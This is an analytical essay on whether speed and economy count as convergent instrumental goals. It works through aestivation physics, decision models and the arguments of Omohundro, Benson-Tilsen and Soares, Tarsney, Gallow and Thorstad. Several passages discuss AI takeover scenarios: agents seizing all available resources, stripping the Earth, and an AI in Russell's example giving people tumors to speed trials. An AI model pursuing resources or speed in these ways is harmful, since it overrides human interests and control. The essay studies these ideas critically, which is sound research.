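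The cosmic background radiation is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero (3 K), and it will cool as the universe expands until it reaches a floor of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K in 1.4 trillion years. One joule of energy can erase about 3.5 × 10²² bits at 3 K and 3.9 × 10⁵² bits at the floor, so waiting multiplies the computation a joule can power by about 10³⁰. The Earth's mass converted to energy would then power more computation than the whole observable universe could power today.

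The practical gain from waiting would be smaller. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that quantum effects will replace heat as the main limit on error correction at about 10⁻⁸ K, which the universe will reach in around 270 billion years. They suggest that a civilization might reasonably start computing then, when each joule would support about 300 million times as much computation as it does today.

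Unlike the wine, which keeps improving, the universe eventually reaches a final temperature, after which a civilization gains nothing by waiting longer. This avoids what Sandberg and colleagues call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The civilization should still compute slowly, because fast computation heats the machinery. As long as this heating sets the machinery's temperature, using energy at a tenth of the rate allows about 1.8 times as many erasures in total.

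The dormant civilization still expands early, because an earlier start lets it colonize a larger volume. It postpones only the use of the resources it gathers. Sandberg and colleagues expect such a civilization to have little reason to discount the future, because it would have removed most dangers and could switch itself off during the wait. They also think it would have little left to learn from the universe in its present state. This partly answers the concern that waiting has an opportunity cost, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) lists among the criticisms of aestivation.

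Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) also raise a serious objection to the physics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They argue that a computer uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of its greatest possible disorder. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. Suppose a civilization has a hot rock and a cold rock. It can run an engine on the heat flowing between them and use the engine to erase bits, pushing the disorder into the cold rock, until both rocks are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on the rocks, not on the temperature of the sky, so it loses nothing by starting now.

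The universe is full of such differences. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization has no reason to wait before it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within that matter. Only after that would it have to push disorder into the background radiation and benefit from waiting. Suppose its matter is by then ten times as hot as the radiation. If it waits until the radiation is a thousand times colder, their formula gives about 1,500 times as many erasures as it would get by starting at once and continuing as the radiation cools.

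Even at that stage, the civilization could build a container, trap some of the radiation inside, and use it as a new store of negentropy while the sky outside keeps cooling. This works as long as there is spare matter for containers, so the cooling of the universe is another reason to take control of matter. Bennett and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to goals other than computation. A civilization that wanted to arrange galaxies into works of art would face the same choice.

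Sandberg confirmed that the critics had summarized his group's argument fairly, so the disagreement is about the physics. The critics have the stronger case, because the original argument assumes that the background radiation is the only place to put disorder. They admit that their own model is crude and that a more realistic account of the radiation might undermine both arguments. But their objection doesn't show that a patient civilization should compute early, because a civilization that already controls a store of negentropy and can preserve it perfectly can erase the same number of bits now or later. It has reason to hurry only to secure matter it doesn't yet control, because that matter keeps losing negentropy.

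### Waiting for information

An agent may also wait because it expects to learn something. Suppose it can flood a valley to create a lake, and can't undo the flood. There is a 60% chance that the lake would be worth 10 and a 40% chance that it would do damage and be worth −10. A survey will determine which by next year.

Flooding the valley now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for the survey and flooding the valley only if the result is favorable is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so an agent that doesn't discount waits. An agent with γ = 0.9 also waits, since 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 is still more than 2. The agent would flood the valley now only if its discount factor were below 1/3.

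The benefit of waiting depends on how unsure the agent is. The last column gives the chance of losing the opportunity during the year above which an agent that doesn't discount should act now:

| Chance that the lake is good | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Risk that makes acting now better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 25% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1.0% |

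When the agent is very unsure, it should wait even if it will probably lose the opportunity, but when it is nearly certain, even a small risk of losing the opportunity is enough reason to act.

Waiting is better only if the act is hard to undo. If the agent could drain the lake next year without loss, flooding the valley now would also be worth 6, and the agent would be indifferent between flooding now and waiting. What the agent learns must also be able to change its decision. If the lake would be worth either 2 or 10, the agent should flood the valley whatever the survey finds, so it gains nothing by waiting. If the only way to find out is to flood part of the valley, the agent has a reason to start early with a small trial.

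Unlike the wine, this reason to wait normally runs out. Once the survey is complete, another year adds nothing.

### How much risk ends the wait

Defenders of speed can reply that no real agent is perfectly safe, and that even a tiny hazard rate makes later success less likely. How tiny it can be depends on what the agent gains by waiting:

| Case | Risk above which waiting is no longer worthwhile |
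|---|---|
| Pressing the button | Any risk at all |
| A million years of checking to raise certainty from 99% to 99.1% | 1 in a billion per year |
| Hutter's reward, already at step k | 1 in k² per step |
| Wine that improves by a fixed amount each year, already t years old | About 1 in t per year |
| The go player's first week of lessons | 1.3% per week |
| Wine that improves by 5% each year | 4.8% per year |
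| Aestivation for the full gain of 10³⁰ | 1 in 20 billion per year |

The reply is strongest against the button example. Waiting gains the agent nothing, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the button will break before the next step makes pressing now strictly better. If the agent's logic is consistent and it knows of this risk, it can't prove that waiting is just as good.

The reply is also strong against aestivation, even if the physics is right. At a hazard rate of one in a billion per year, a civilization's chance of surviving 1.4 trillion years is about one in 10⁶⁰⁸, far too small for a 10³⁰-fold gain to make up for. For the wait to be worthwhile, the civilization would have to expect less than one fatal disaster every 20 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe. Spreading out might achieve this if surviving colonies could replace lost ones, but not if a single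 rival or a shared fault could destroy them all.

In other cases, risk shortens the wait without making the agent hasty. If Hutter's agent faces a one-in-a-million risk per step, it still waits until about step 1,000. For a more ordinary case, suppose the agent with the proof starts with a draft that is 99% certain to be correct, each check takes a day, and the project has a 5% chance of failing each year. The agent should make six checks, which raise the chance that the proof is correct to 99.98%, and then publish instead of checking forever.

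A steady risk can't end the wait if the reward grows faster than the risk accumulates. Suppose the wine improves by 5% a year and has a 1% chance of being lost each year. The expected value of drinking it then rises by about 4% with every year of delay. Planning to wait 500 years has about 260 million times the expected value of drinking it today, although the bottle has less than a 1% chance of surviving that long. An owner who keeps waiting for this reason is certain to lose the wine eventually. Only a limit on the improvement can end such a wait, as in the growth model.

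## Economy as a candidate for a universal instrumental value

Speed saves time, and economy saves the other resources an agent needs, such as energy, materials and storage. Economy is harder to defend as a universal instrumental value, because an agent gains from saving a resource only if it can use what it saves.

### Omohundro's efficiency drive

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes rational agents as devices that convert resources into whatever they value. Every calculation and act of construction takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). An agent can get more of what it wants by acquiring more of these resources or by getting more out of those it already has. Omohundro calls the tendency to do the second the efficiency drive.

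In software, he expects agents to improve their algorithms and compress their data. For example, a system could keep data compressed in main memory and unpack it only in the small, fast memory next to the processor, which he thinks is too complicated for human programmers to attempt. The LessWrong Wiki adds that an agent would replace physical events with computer simulations wherever a simulation would serve its goal equally well.

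In his talk *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argues that self-improving systems divide their resources by a universal principle. He illustrates this "resource balance principle" with the human body. A bigger heart pumps blood better and bigger lungs take in more air, but they compete for space in the chest. If a little extra space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the body works better with a larger heart and smaller lungs. In the best design, a little extra space would help equally in either organ.

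The same reasoning applies to a factory. Suppose an agent has 100 units of electricity to divide between two paperclip machines. With x units, the first makes 10√x paperclips and the second makes 20√x. An equal split produces 212 paperclips, but an extra unit would then add about 0.7 paperclips in the first machine and 1.4 in the second. The agent should therefore shift electricity to the second machine until an extra unit would add the same amount in either, which happens at 20 units and 80 units. It then makes 224 paperclips. It could instead make the original 212 with only 90 units. The balance principle applies to both choices, but an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will use all 100 units.

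Omohundro also applies the principle to memory. An agent keeps memories only to make better decisions later, so it should store important lessons (such as what it learned from meeting a tiger) in full, compress less important experiences, and forget those that will never matter again.

He also argues more generally that waste is a kind of irrationality. His term for anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards is "vulnerability". Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel without being better off. He recalls a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution removes such faults only in situations that animals encounter, whereas an agent that can inspect its own design has a reason to remove them in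 advance. On this view, waste always leaves an agent less able to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is.

### When a saved unit has no other use

The main objection is that an agent loses something by wasting a resource only if the resource is scarce and has another use that serves the same goal. If the driver in the example has free fuel and nothing else to do, the driver loses nothing by driving in circles. Omohundro allows for this, since he says the drives follow if an agent's goals are "improved by having more resources", which he thinks is true of almost any goal.

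Suppose an agent has 100 units of some resource and a one-off goal. If it spends R units, its chance of success is

1 − e^(−R/10)

The first 50 units give the agent a 99.3% chance of success, and the other 50 raise that to 99.995%. If the spare units have no other purpose, the agent still uses all 100, because even a tiny gain is better than none.

Now suppose that success is worth 1 and each unit left over is worth 0.001. At any point, spending one more unit adds about 0.1 × e^(−R/10) to the chance of success. The agent should stop when this falls to 0.001, which happens at about 46 units. Other values for a spare unit give these results:

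| Value of each spare unit | Units spent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.995% |
| 0.00001 | 92 | 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 46 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 23 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

The agent has the same goal and the same skill in every row, so how much it uses depends only on what else it could do with the resource. In the last row, it doesn't try, because the first unit would add slightly less to its chance of success than that unit is worth unspent.

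Defenders of economy can reply that an agent needs very little reason to save something. The hundredth unit adds only about five millionths to the chance of success, so the agent will keep that unit if it has any better use for it, and there are several reasons to expect that it will have one.

One reason for an agent to economize is that it may not know what it will need later. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power make an agent more effective at pursuing any ends it sets for itself. He takes this as some support for the claim that acquiring resources is a convergent goal. His argument also supports saving, since a saved unit of a resource is as useful as a newly acquired one.

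*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a related result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Gallow finds that if we assume little about who designed an agent, only a few values are likely to be widely pursued: keeping options open, keeping one's present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Economy isn't among them, but the first is a reason to save, because an agent with resources in reserve has more options. The third can be a reason to spend, since spending the last 50 units in the example only reduces the role of chance.

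Agents may also have several goals at once. Thorstad uses this point against the claim that agents will seek power no matter what they must sacrifice for it, but it helps the case for economy. An agent that wants to prove a theorem and build a bridge can use the resources it saves on the proof for the bridge.

These replies show that many agents would place some value on spare resources, but not that those agents would use few resources. An agent that values a spare unit at 0.00001 saves only eight units out of 100. If it is saving those eight for another project, it will eventually spend them too.

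An agent can often use spare resources within the original project too. Tarsney notes that, for an expected-utility maximizer, free information never has negative value. Such an agent can therefore use idle computers to look for mistakes in its work without expecting to do worse. It expects to do better if there is any chance that the search would lead it to a better decision.

### Wasting nothing and using everything

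Getting more from each unit of a resource is useful to many more agents than using few units. Suppose a better method doubles what each unit achieves, so the chance of success with R units rises from 1 − e^(−R/10) to 1 − e^(−R/5). An agent with ten units sees its chance rise from 63% to 86%. An agent with 100 units and no other use for them gains less than 0.005 percentage points. It still prefers the better method if switching is free, but would give up almost nothing for it.

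The better method may reduce or increase the amount the agent uses. If a spare unit is worth 0.001, the agent uses about 26 units instead of 46. If a spare unit is worth 0.08, it uses 4.6 units instead of 2.2 because more attempts are now worthwhile, and its chance of success rises from 20% to 60%. Economists call an increase in consumption caused by greater efficiency the Jevons paradox.

Omohundro's own account of the efficiency drive doesn't predict low consumption. In his Singularity Summit talk, he describes an agent that does more by making better use of the same resources. He later wrote that autonomous systems will try to make "every joule of energy, every atom" count towards their goals. An agent can make every atom count only by using every atom, so an agent that wastes nothing may still consume everything within reach.

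If designers want an agent that uses few resources, they have to build that into its goal. Omohundro suggests goals that limit resource use, though he expects such agents would still be under pressure to acquire more. Some other goals reward thrift indirectly, depending on what counts as success.

### Conflicts with speed and certainty

Even an agent with a use for its savings may have stronger reasons to spend, such as finishing sooner. Some computers lose less energy per operation when they run slowly. Suppose the energy per operation is proportional to speed, so that a calculation uses 100 units of energy over 10 days, 50 units over 20 days or 10 units over 100 days. An agent that would give up 10 units of energy for each day sooner it finishes should take 10 days. If it would give up only 0.1 units per day, it should take 100 days. If it cares only about energy, it can always do better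 by running even more slowly, so there is no best finishing date.

Speed and economy don't always conflict. If the same computer also uses 2.5 units a day just by being switched on, total energy use is lowest when the calculation takes 20 days. An agent that planned to take 40 days would save energy by going faster.

An agent can also save time by trying many things at once. Suppose exactly one of ten drugs works, each is equally likely to work, and a trial takes a month. Testing all ten at the same time takes one month and ten trials, while testing them one after another until one works takes an average of 5.5 months and 5.5 trials.

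In an extreme version from Stuart Russell, which Thorstad discusses in his 2026 paper, an AI system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumors so that it can run all its trials at once. Thorstad doubts that an advanced system would understand its instructions so crudely. But anyone who can run trials in parallel faces a less drastic version of the same choice.

Thrift conflicts with certainty as well. Suppose an agent protects its goals by keeping spare copies of them, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of failing each year. The risk of losing all of them in a year is 1% with one copy, 0.01% with two and 0.0001% with three. Each copy takes up the same amount of storage, and the spares usually go unused. An agent that wanted only to use little storage would delete the spares, but one that wanted to get the most from its storage would add copies until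 the space for another would be more useful for something else.

An agent might plan to waste resources as a defense. Omohundro describes "energy encryption", in which a weak agent scrambles its free energy so that only it can unscramble it. If a stronger agent takes over, the weak one throws away the key and the energy becomes useless to both. This threat gives the stronger agent a reason to trade instead of attacking. The weak agent loses little by carrying it out, because it has already lost control of the energy.

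### The effort of saving, and resources that don't keep

Looking for savings uses resources too. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro says that an agent has an incentive to remove its irrationalities only if doing so doesn't take too many resources. Suppose finding a better method takes 5 units and reduces later use by 10%. The search saves more than it uses only if the agent would otherwise use more than 50 units. An agent that needs 46 units for a one-off goal should keep its current method. The agent usually doesn't know in advance what a search will find, so deciding whether to search also takes some effort.

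The last improvements are often the least valuable. In the paperclip factory, the best way to divide the electricity is 20 units and 80. If the agent uses 25 and 75, it loses only about 0.2% of its output. An agent that has roughly balanced its resources therefore has little reason to make the balance exact.

The value of economy also depends on whether the agent can keep what it doesn't use. It can't store time, and leaving a workshop empty today doesn't give it extra space tomorrow. Matter usually survives being used, although the wire in a paperclip isn't available for anything else until someone melts it down. Of Omohundro's four resources, stored free energy best fits the description of a supply that shrinks with use and otherwise lasts.

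An agent often can't save even free energy by leaving it alone. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives rough figures for the energy available on land. A square meter receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on an average square meter hold around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, or about ten days' worth of sunlight. An agent may be able to burn a forest next year instead of this year, but it can't collect this year's sunlight next year.

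The same is true of starlight, which stars give off whether or not anyone collects it. To save this energy, an agent has to build collectors and batteries, which takes more equipment and activity. A rival can also make a resource perishable. If someone else will empty a shared oil field next year, the agent saves nothing by leaving the oil in the ground.

### Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of consumption

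Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite the energy figures to support a mathematical model of when an agent will take resources from a place it doesn't care about. The model divides the universe into regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step, the agent assigns some of its resources to each region and chooses an action there. The resources it assigns determine which actions are possible. An action can change the region's state, and can use up, return or produce resources. The agent keeps any resources it hasn't used up.

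When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It follows a plan that gives the highest possible total. The total doesn't depend on how long the plan took or on what resources are left. An agent in this model therefore has no built-in reason to hurry, and no reason to save a unit of a resource unless a later action could use it.

"Resources" is meant broadly here and includes any technology that makes new actions possible. The model can represent space travel by making distant regions impossible to affect until the agent has spent the resources needed to reach them.

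The theorems concern plans that may need some resources to start, but always return them and at some point produce new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a "cheap lunch". They have in mind projects like building solar panels, which takes energy that the panels later replace. A "free lunch" needs no resources from outside the region.

Their first theorem considers a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. If a cheap lunch is available there, and one of the agent's best plans leaves enough resources free for it, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. This shows only that taking them doesn't harm the agent's goal, since a plan that leaves the region alone may be equally good.

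The second theorem also assumes scarcity, meaning that resources from the region would let the agent achieve a better total elsewhere than it could without them. Every best plan then takes resources from the region. A plan that takes none can't achieve that better total elsewhere, and the agent is indifferent to what happens in the region itself, so such a plan can't be best.

A third theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the difference between the best and worst possible states of a forest is worth 5 to the agent. If wood from the forest would raise the value of everything else from 100 to 110, every best plan takes resources from the forest. If the wood would raise that value only to 104, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent does.

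Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a "Bit Universe". Each region is a row of cells that each contain 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose the agent starts with no energy and doesn't care about one region, which has 100 unburned cells. The other regions contain 250 zeros, all equally important. The agent can burn the 100 cells and use the energy to turn 100 zeros into 1s, then burn 75 of the remaining zeros to change the other 75, for a total of 175 new 1s. If it left the unimportant region alone, it could burn half the zeros to change the other half, to get only 125. The better plan wastes no energy, and it leaves nothing but Xs in the unimportant region.

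This result depends on the agent having enough uses for the energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent will burn all the cells in the unimportant region, or all but one, as long as there are at least as many zeros elsewhere as the region has cells. If there were only three zeros elsewhere, the agent would need only three units of energy. After burning three cells, it would be indifferent between burning and sparing the other 97.

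Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that "intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources" under very general assumptions. The second theorem supports this when extra resources always help, but not when the agent already has enough. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that plentiful energy elsewhere isn't enough to protect the Earth, and that one would have to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yielded. This is a good answer for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. But an agent that has all the resources its goal can use gains nothing from stripping the Earth, even if it yields a surplus.

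The model also leaves out several of the difficulties with economy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, so it never has to spend effort looking for savings. They suggest extending the model to agents with limited reasoning, which might have further convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power.

In his 2024 paper, Thorstad objects that theorems of this kind assume little about how people will design agents and usually leave out moral understanding. An agent that thought it wrong to strip an inhabited region would give that region's state a high value. The third theorem would then apply only if the gain elsewhere was even larger, so we can't use the model to predict what the agent would do without specifying how much it values the region's state.

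Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an alternative kind of agent that accepts any plan above a certain standard, an idea they trace to Herbert Simon in 1956. Such an agent wouldn't necessarily be thrifty. In the earlier example, an agent that required a 99% chance of success would accept a plan that spends 46 units or one that spends all 100. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that the agent might also meet its standard by building a second, powerful agent that maximizes.

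## Speed and economy compared across kinds of goal

What an agent would give up for speed or for economy depends on its goal. To see how much, suppose that agents with different goals all face the same choice among three plans:

| Plan | Time | Resources used | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | 90 units | 80% |
| B | 10 years | 20 units | 80% |
| C | 10 years | 90 units | 95% |

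Plan A is fast, Plan B is economical, and Plan C is reliable. Unless stated otherwise, the agent has 90 units, nothing endangers the project, and leftover time and units have no other use.

### One success

An agent that wants a single success, doesn't discount and gets only one attempt picks C, because C has a 95% chance of success and the others have 80%. It is indifferent between A and B, and it wouldn't accept any reduction in its chance of success to save nine years or 70 units.

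If the agent discounts by 5% a year, A is worth 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, C is worth 0.95 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.57, and B is worth 0.48. The agent picks A, and would still pick it if A's chance of success were just above 60%. It would switch to C if its discount rate were below about 1.9% a year.

If the agent doesn't discount but has a five-year deadline, it also picks A, because the other two plans can't finish in time. It would pick A even if A had only a 1% chance of success. But it wouldn't give up anything to finish in the first year instead of the fifth.

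These results change if the agent can try again after a failure. With 90 units and no time limit, it can attempt B up to four times, which gives it a 99.8% chance of at least one success. With ten years and unlimited units, it can attempt A up to ten times, and the chance that every attempt fails is about one in ten million. So an agent that needs only one success may have a good reason to act faster or use fewer units, because both leave room for more attempts.

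### As many successes as possible

Now suppose the agent wants as many successes as it can get from its 90 units and has unlimited time. Four attempts at B give it 3.2 successes on average, compared with 0.95 from one attempt at C and 0.8 from one attempt at A. It picks B, and would still pick it if each attempt had only a 24% chance of success.

If the same agent has ten years and unlimited units, but can make only one attempt at a time, it picks A because ten attempts give it 8 successes on average, while B and C each allow only one attempt. It would prefer A to C even if each attempt at A had only a 10% chance of success.

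The agent wants the same thing in both cases. It saves units when they are scarce and saves time when that is scarce.

### Other kinds of goal

Some agents aim to maintain a state, such as keeping a lamp lit for as long as possible. If the lamp burns 10 units of oil a year, 90 units last nine years. At 5 units a year, the same oil would last 18 years, so this agent would give up a lot to use less oil. It can't finish its task sooner by working faster, but it has a reason to act quickly if the lamp goes out. If it only had to keep the lamp lit for five years, it would already have enough oil.

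Suppose another agent's project is to prevent a harm by reinforcing a dam. The dam could burst in any year until the work is finished, and it will certainly burst one day if the work fails. At a risk of 2% a year, A gives the dam a 78.4% chance of never bursting and C gives it 77.6%. The agent picks A if the risk is above about 1.9% a year and C if it is lower, which is the same threshold as for the discount rate.

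An agent that has to act on a set date, such as one preparing a firework display for a night ten years away, picks C, because finishing after one year would only mean storing the fireworks for another nine years.

Finally, an agent may have a goal it can fully satisfy, such as getting three successes, with no use for a fourth and no time limit. With 90 units, it must use B, which gives it an 82% chance of at least three. With 9,000 units, any plan is almost certain to give it three, so it gains almost nothing from economy. An agent that wants as many successes as possible would still choose B with 9,000 units, because B averages 360 successes, compared with 95 for C.

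The table shows the most that each agent would give up, with C as the alternative where there is a figure:

| Goal | Plan | For speed | For economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success, one attempt | C | Nothing | Nothing |
| One success, discounted at 5% a year | A | 35 percentage points to save nine years | Nothing |
| One success within five years | A | Almost any chance of success to meet the deadline, nothing to beat it | Nothing |
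| As many successes as possible from 90 units | B | Nothing | 71 points per attempt to save 70 units |
| As many successes as possible in ten years | A | 85 points per attempt to save nine years | Nothing |
| Keeping a lamp lit | Not applicable | Something, but only when the lamp is out | A lot if oil is scarce |
| Keeping a dam from bursting | A or C | More as the risk rises | Nothing |
| Acting on a date ten years away | C | Nothing | Nothing |
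| Three successes, no time limit | B with 90 units | Nothing | A lot until it has enough units |

The table shows that neither speed nor economy is worth a lot to agents with every kind of goal. But we can't count its rows to find out what most agents would do, because nobody knows how common each kind of goal is.

### Breaking ties and paying a price

Many of the entries are "nothing" only because the example assumes no danger and no other use for what the agent saves. Suppose instead that the project has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed each year. The agent that wants one success now prefers A to B, because A succeeds 79.9% of the time and B 79.2%. But it still picks C, which succeeds 94.1% of the time. At this level of risk, it would give up less than one percentage point of success probability to save nine years, and choosing A over C would mean giving up 15.

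Economy can break the tie too. If each spare unit is worth 0.00001 of a success and there is no danger, the agent prefers B to A. If there is some danger, it prefers A when the yearly risk is more than about ten times the value of a spare unit.

Calling speed and economy "convergent" could mean that most agents would choose whichever of two otherwise equal plans is faster or uses fewer resources, or that they would accept a substantial loss for the sake of speed or economy. Bostrom's definition requires only that something would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, even if only slightly, so it doesn't imply that agents would give up much reliability.

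Thorstad similarly argues that warnings about AI takeover need a claim about how far agents would go to gain power, and that showing that power is useful doesn't establish that claim.

### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney gives a formal account of what it means for most agents to choose something. He imagines an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose final goals we know nothing about. Its goals are a random draw that favors no outcome over any other and excludes no set of preferences, except that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He then defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two positions:

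- **Weak:** the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other.
- **Strict:** it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- **Absolute:** it is practically certain to choose the higher-ranked position.

Each must hold for every random draw that meets the conditions.

Suppose an agent must choose between finishing a project in year one and finishing it in year ten. If the date is part of the outcome, the agent is as likely to prefer the late date as the early one. If it isn't, the agent is indifferent and chooses at random. Finishing early and finishing late are therefore both only weakly convergent.

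The ability to finish early is useful to more kinds of agent than an early finish itself. Suppose one machine can finish a project early or in year ten, and another can finish it only in year ten. An agent that wants the early date needs the flexible machine, while an agent that wants the late date can use either. If half the agents want each date, and those that can use either machine choose at random, 75% choose the flexible one. Tarsney proves more generally that a position is strictly convergent if it offers everything another position offers and something more. Spare resources meet this condition if the agent can throw them away without loss.

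He also proves that a position is absolutely convergent if it increases the agent's options in every direction, so that the agent can get slightly more of whatever it wants. All-purpose resources such as energy might do this, though he admits this takes "quite a bit of idealization". Extra working time might too, for the same reason. These results support wanting fast tools and large reserves, but they don't show that an agent would use the tools to finish early or leave the reserves unspent.

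The results also don't determine how an agent would choose between nine spare years and 70 spare units, because neither offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can be even weakly convergent. His proof compares two kinds of control. With ten possible outcomes, for example, one position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25%, while the other nine share the remaining 75% equally.

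Suppose an agent can choose between two positions, one that lets it rule out any single outcome and one that lets it raise any single outcome's chance to 25%. An "easy to please" agent, which likes every outcome except one, should rule out the bad one, because that gives it a 100% chance of an outcome it likes, compared with 92% in the other position. A "hard to please" agent, which likes only one outcome, should raise that outcome's chance to 25%, because ruling out one of the others would leave it at 11%. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't predict which position an unknown agent would choose. The same may well be true of a choice between spare time and spare resources.

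Tarsney thinks convergence is a better guide to agents that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most such agents would want that power and might accept large losses to get it. But an agent with that much power could choose almost any finishing date, so this doesn't imply that it would hurry either.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

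Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, like Thorstad, distinguishes what is useful to an agent from what the agent will pursue. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. If gaining power requires giving up nothing, he argues, power is useful only in the sense that free birthday candles are useful, and nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will carry them.

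Some people have suggested to Gallow that acquiring resources or technology would cost a superintelligence much less than it costs people. He replies that this assumes something about the superintelligence's desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. His reply is only partly convincing. How much it matters to an agent to lose time or resources does depend on its desires, but how much time or resources a task takes depends on the agent's abilities.

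Gallow also considers an agent with random desires, but lets it care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. This weakens the argument for spare resources, because an agent might dislike throwing a resource away even if it then reaches the same outcome it would have reached without that resource. Under his assumptions, for any two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

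When there are more than two options, an agent whose desires follow a bell curve is slightly more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. For the three plans, C has a 35% chance of being best, and A and B have 33% each. The calculation treats each plan's success and failure as separate outcomes and assumes that the agent is as likely to want a failure as a success. We could therefore predict little about a completely unknown agent, but we can predict more about one that we know wants the project to succeed.

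Another of Gallow's results favors delay. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the same paper, describes an agent that is offered a different prize each day and can either take it or wait for the next one. The game ends when the agent takes a prize. If there are ten prizes and the agent's desires are random, the first prize is its favorite only one time in ten. The agent therefore waits on the first day 90% of the time, although it has no general preference for later dates.

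This is why Gallow counts keeping options open among the few convergent values, but he warns that it isn't the same as a tendency to stay alive. If an agent can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives, then an agent that tends to keep its options open leans toward playing.

A commenter on the draft objected that comparing complete plans hides a tendency in their first steps. In their example, an agent makes small changes to the world over a million steps, and can use the first step to improve its technology so that every later change is ten times as large. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, but nearly all the best plans could still begin with the improvement. The objection is a good one because predictions about what agents will pursue are usually about their first steps. It supports Omohundro's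 argument for early improvements, but doesn't show that the agent would finish early, since every agent in the example uses all million steps.

### Sooner than what?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that an action helps with a goal only in comparison with some other action. A million dollars is more useful than nothing to someone who wants a stick of gum, but no more useful than one dollar. He argues that extreme resources plausibly help with almost any goal when compared with no resources, but not when compared with a moderate amount.

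The same objection applies to speed. For almost any goal, finishing in one year is better than never finishing, but an agent has a reason to hurry only if finishing in one year is also better than finishing in ten. The table shows that this is true only for some goals. Similarly, using 20 units instead of 90 helps an agent only if it can do something with the other 70.

Sharadin considers another view, on which an action helps with a goal if it makes the world match the goal's description more closely. A world where a bridge opens in year one and a world where it opens in year ten match the goal "there is a bridge" equally well. If the match is all that counts, speed helps only when the goal mentions a date. But he notes that defenders of this view usually also count raising the chance of success as helping.

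His objection is weaker against speed than against extreme resources. For a one-off project under a steady risk, finishing earlier is always better, all else equal, whereas more resources stop helping once the agent has enough.

The help may still be very small. Sharadin sets aside how strong such reasons are, though he thinks that reasons to acquire extreme resources, if they exist, are likely to be very weak. He also distinguishes having extreme resources from pursuing them, which is harder and can fail in more ways. Likewise, an agent may benefit from having finished early and still be right not to rush, if rushing lowers its chance of success from 95% to 80%.

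### Does speed outrank economy?

One argument for ranking speed above economy is that an agent can acquire and store many resources, but not time. If it runs short of energy, it can look for more, but if it runs short of time before a deadline, it has to work faster.

Part of this argument holds up. Suppose an agent wants as many successes as possible in 40 years and can make only one attempt at a time. If it has 90 units and cannot get more, it should attempt B four times, for an average of 3.2 successes. If it receives another 90 units every year, it should attempt A every year, for an average of 32 successes. The agent cannot acquire more years, but if it can acquire more resources, it should switch from saving resources to saving time.

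But an agent can often do more in the years it has by running attempts in parallel. Suppose it has ten years and 900 units. If it can make only one attempt at a time, it should favor speed and attempt A ten times, for 8 successes. If it can run attempts in parallel, it should favor economy and start 45 attempts at B, for 36 successes.

Speed also has the disadvantage that the time it saves can't be stored. An agent that chooses B over A saves 70 units and, if they can be stored, can wait until it finds a use for them. Choosing A over B frees nine years instead, but those years begin immediately and bring no benefit if the agent has nothing else to do.

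A better argument for ranking speed above economy is that finishing sooner leaves less time for something to go wrong, which helps even if the agent has no use for the time it saves. Saving resources helps only if the agent has another use for them. When plans for a one-off goal are otherwise equally good, speed is therefore more likely than economy to give the agent a reason to choose one.

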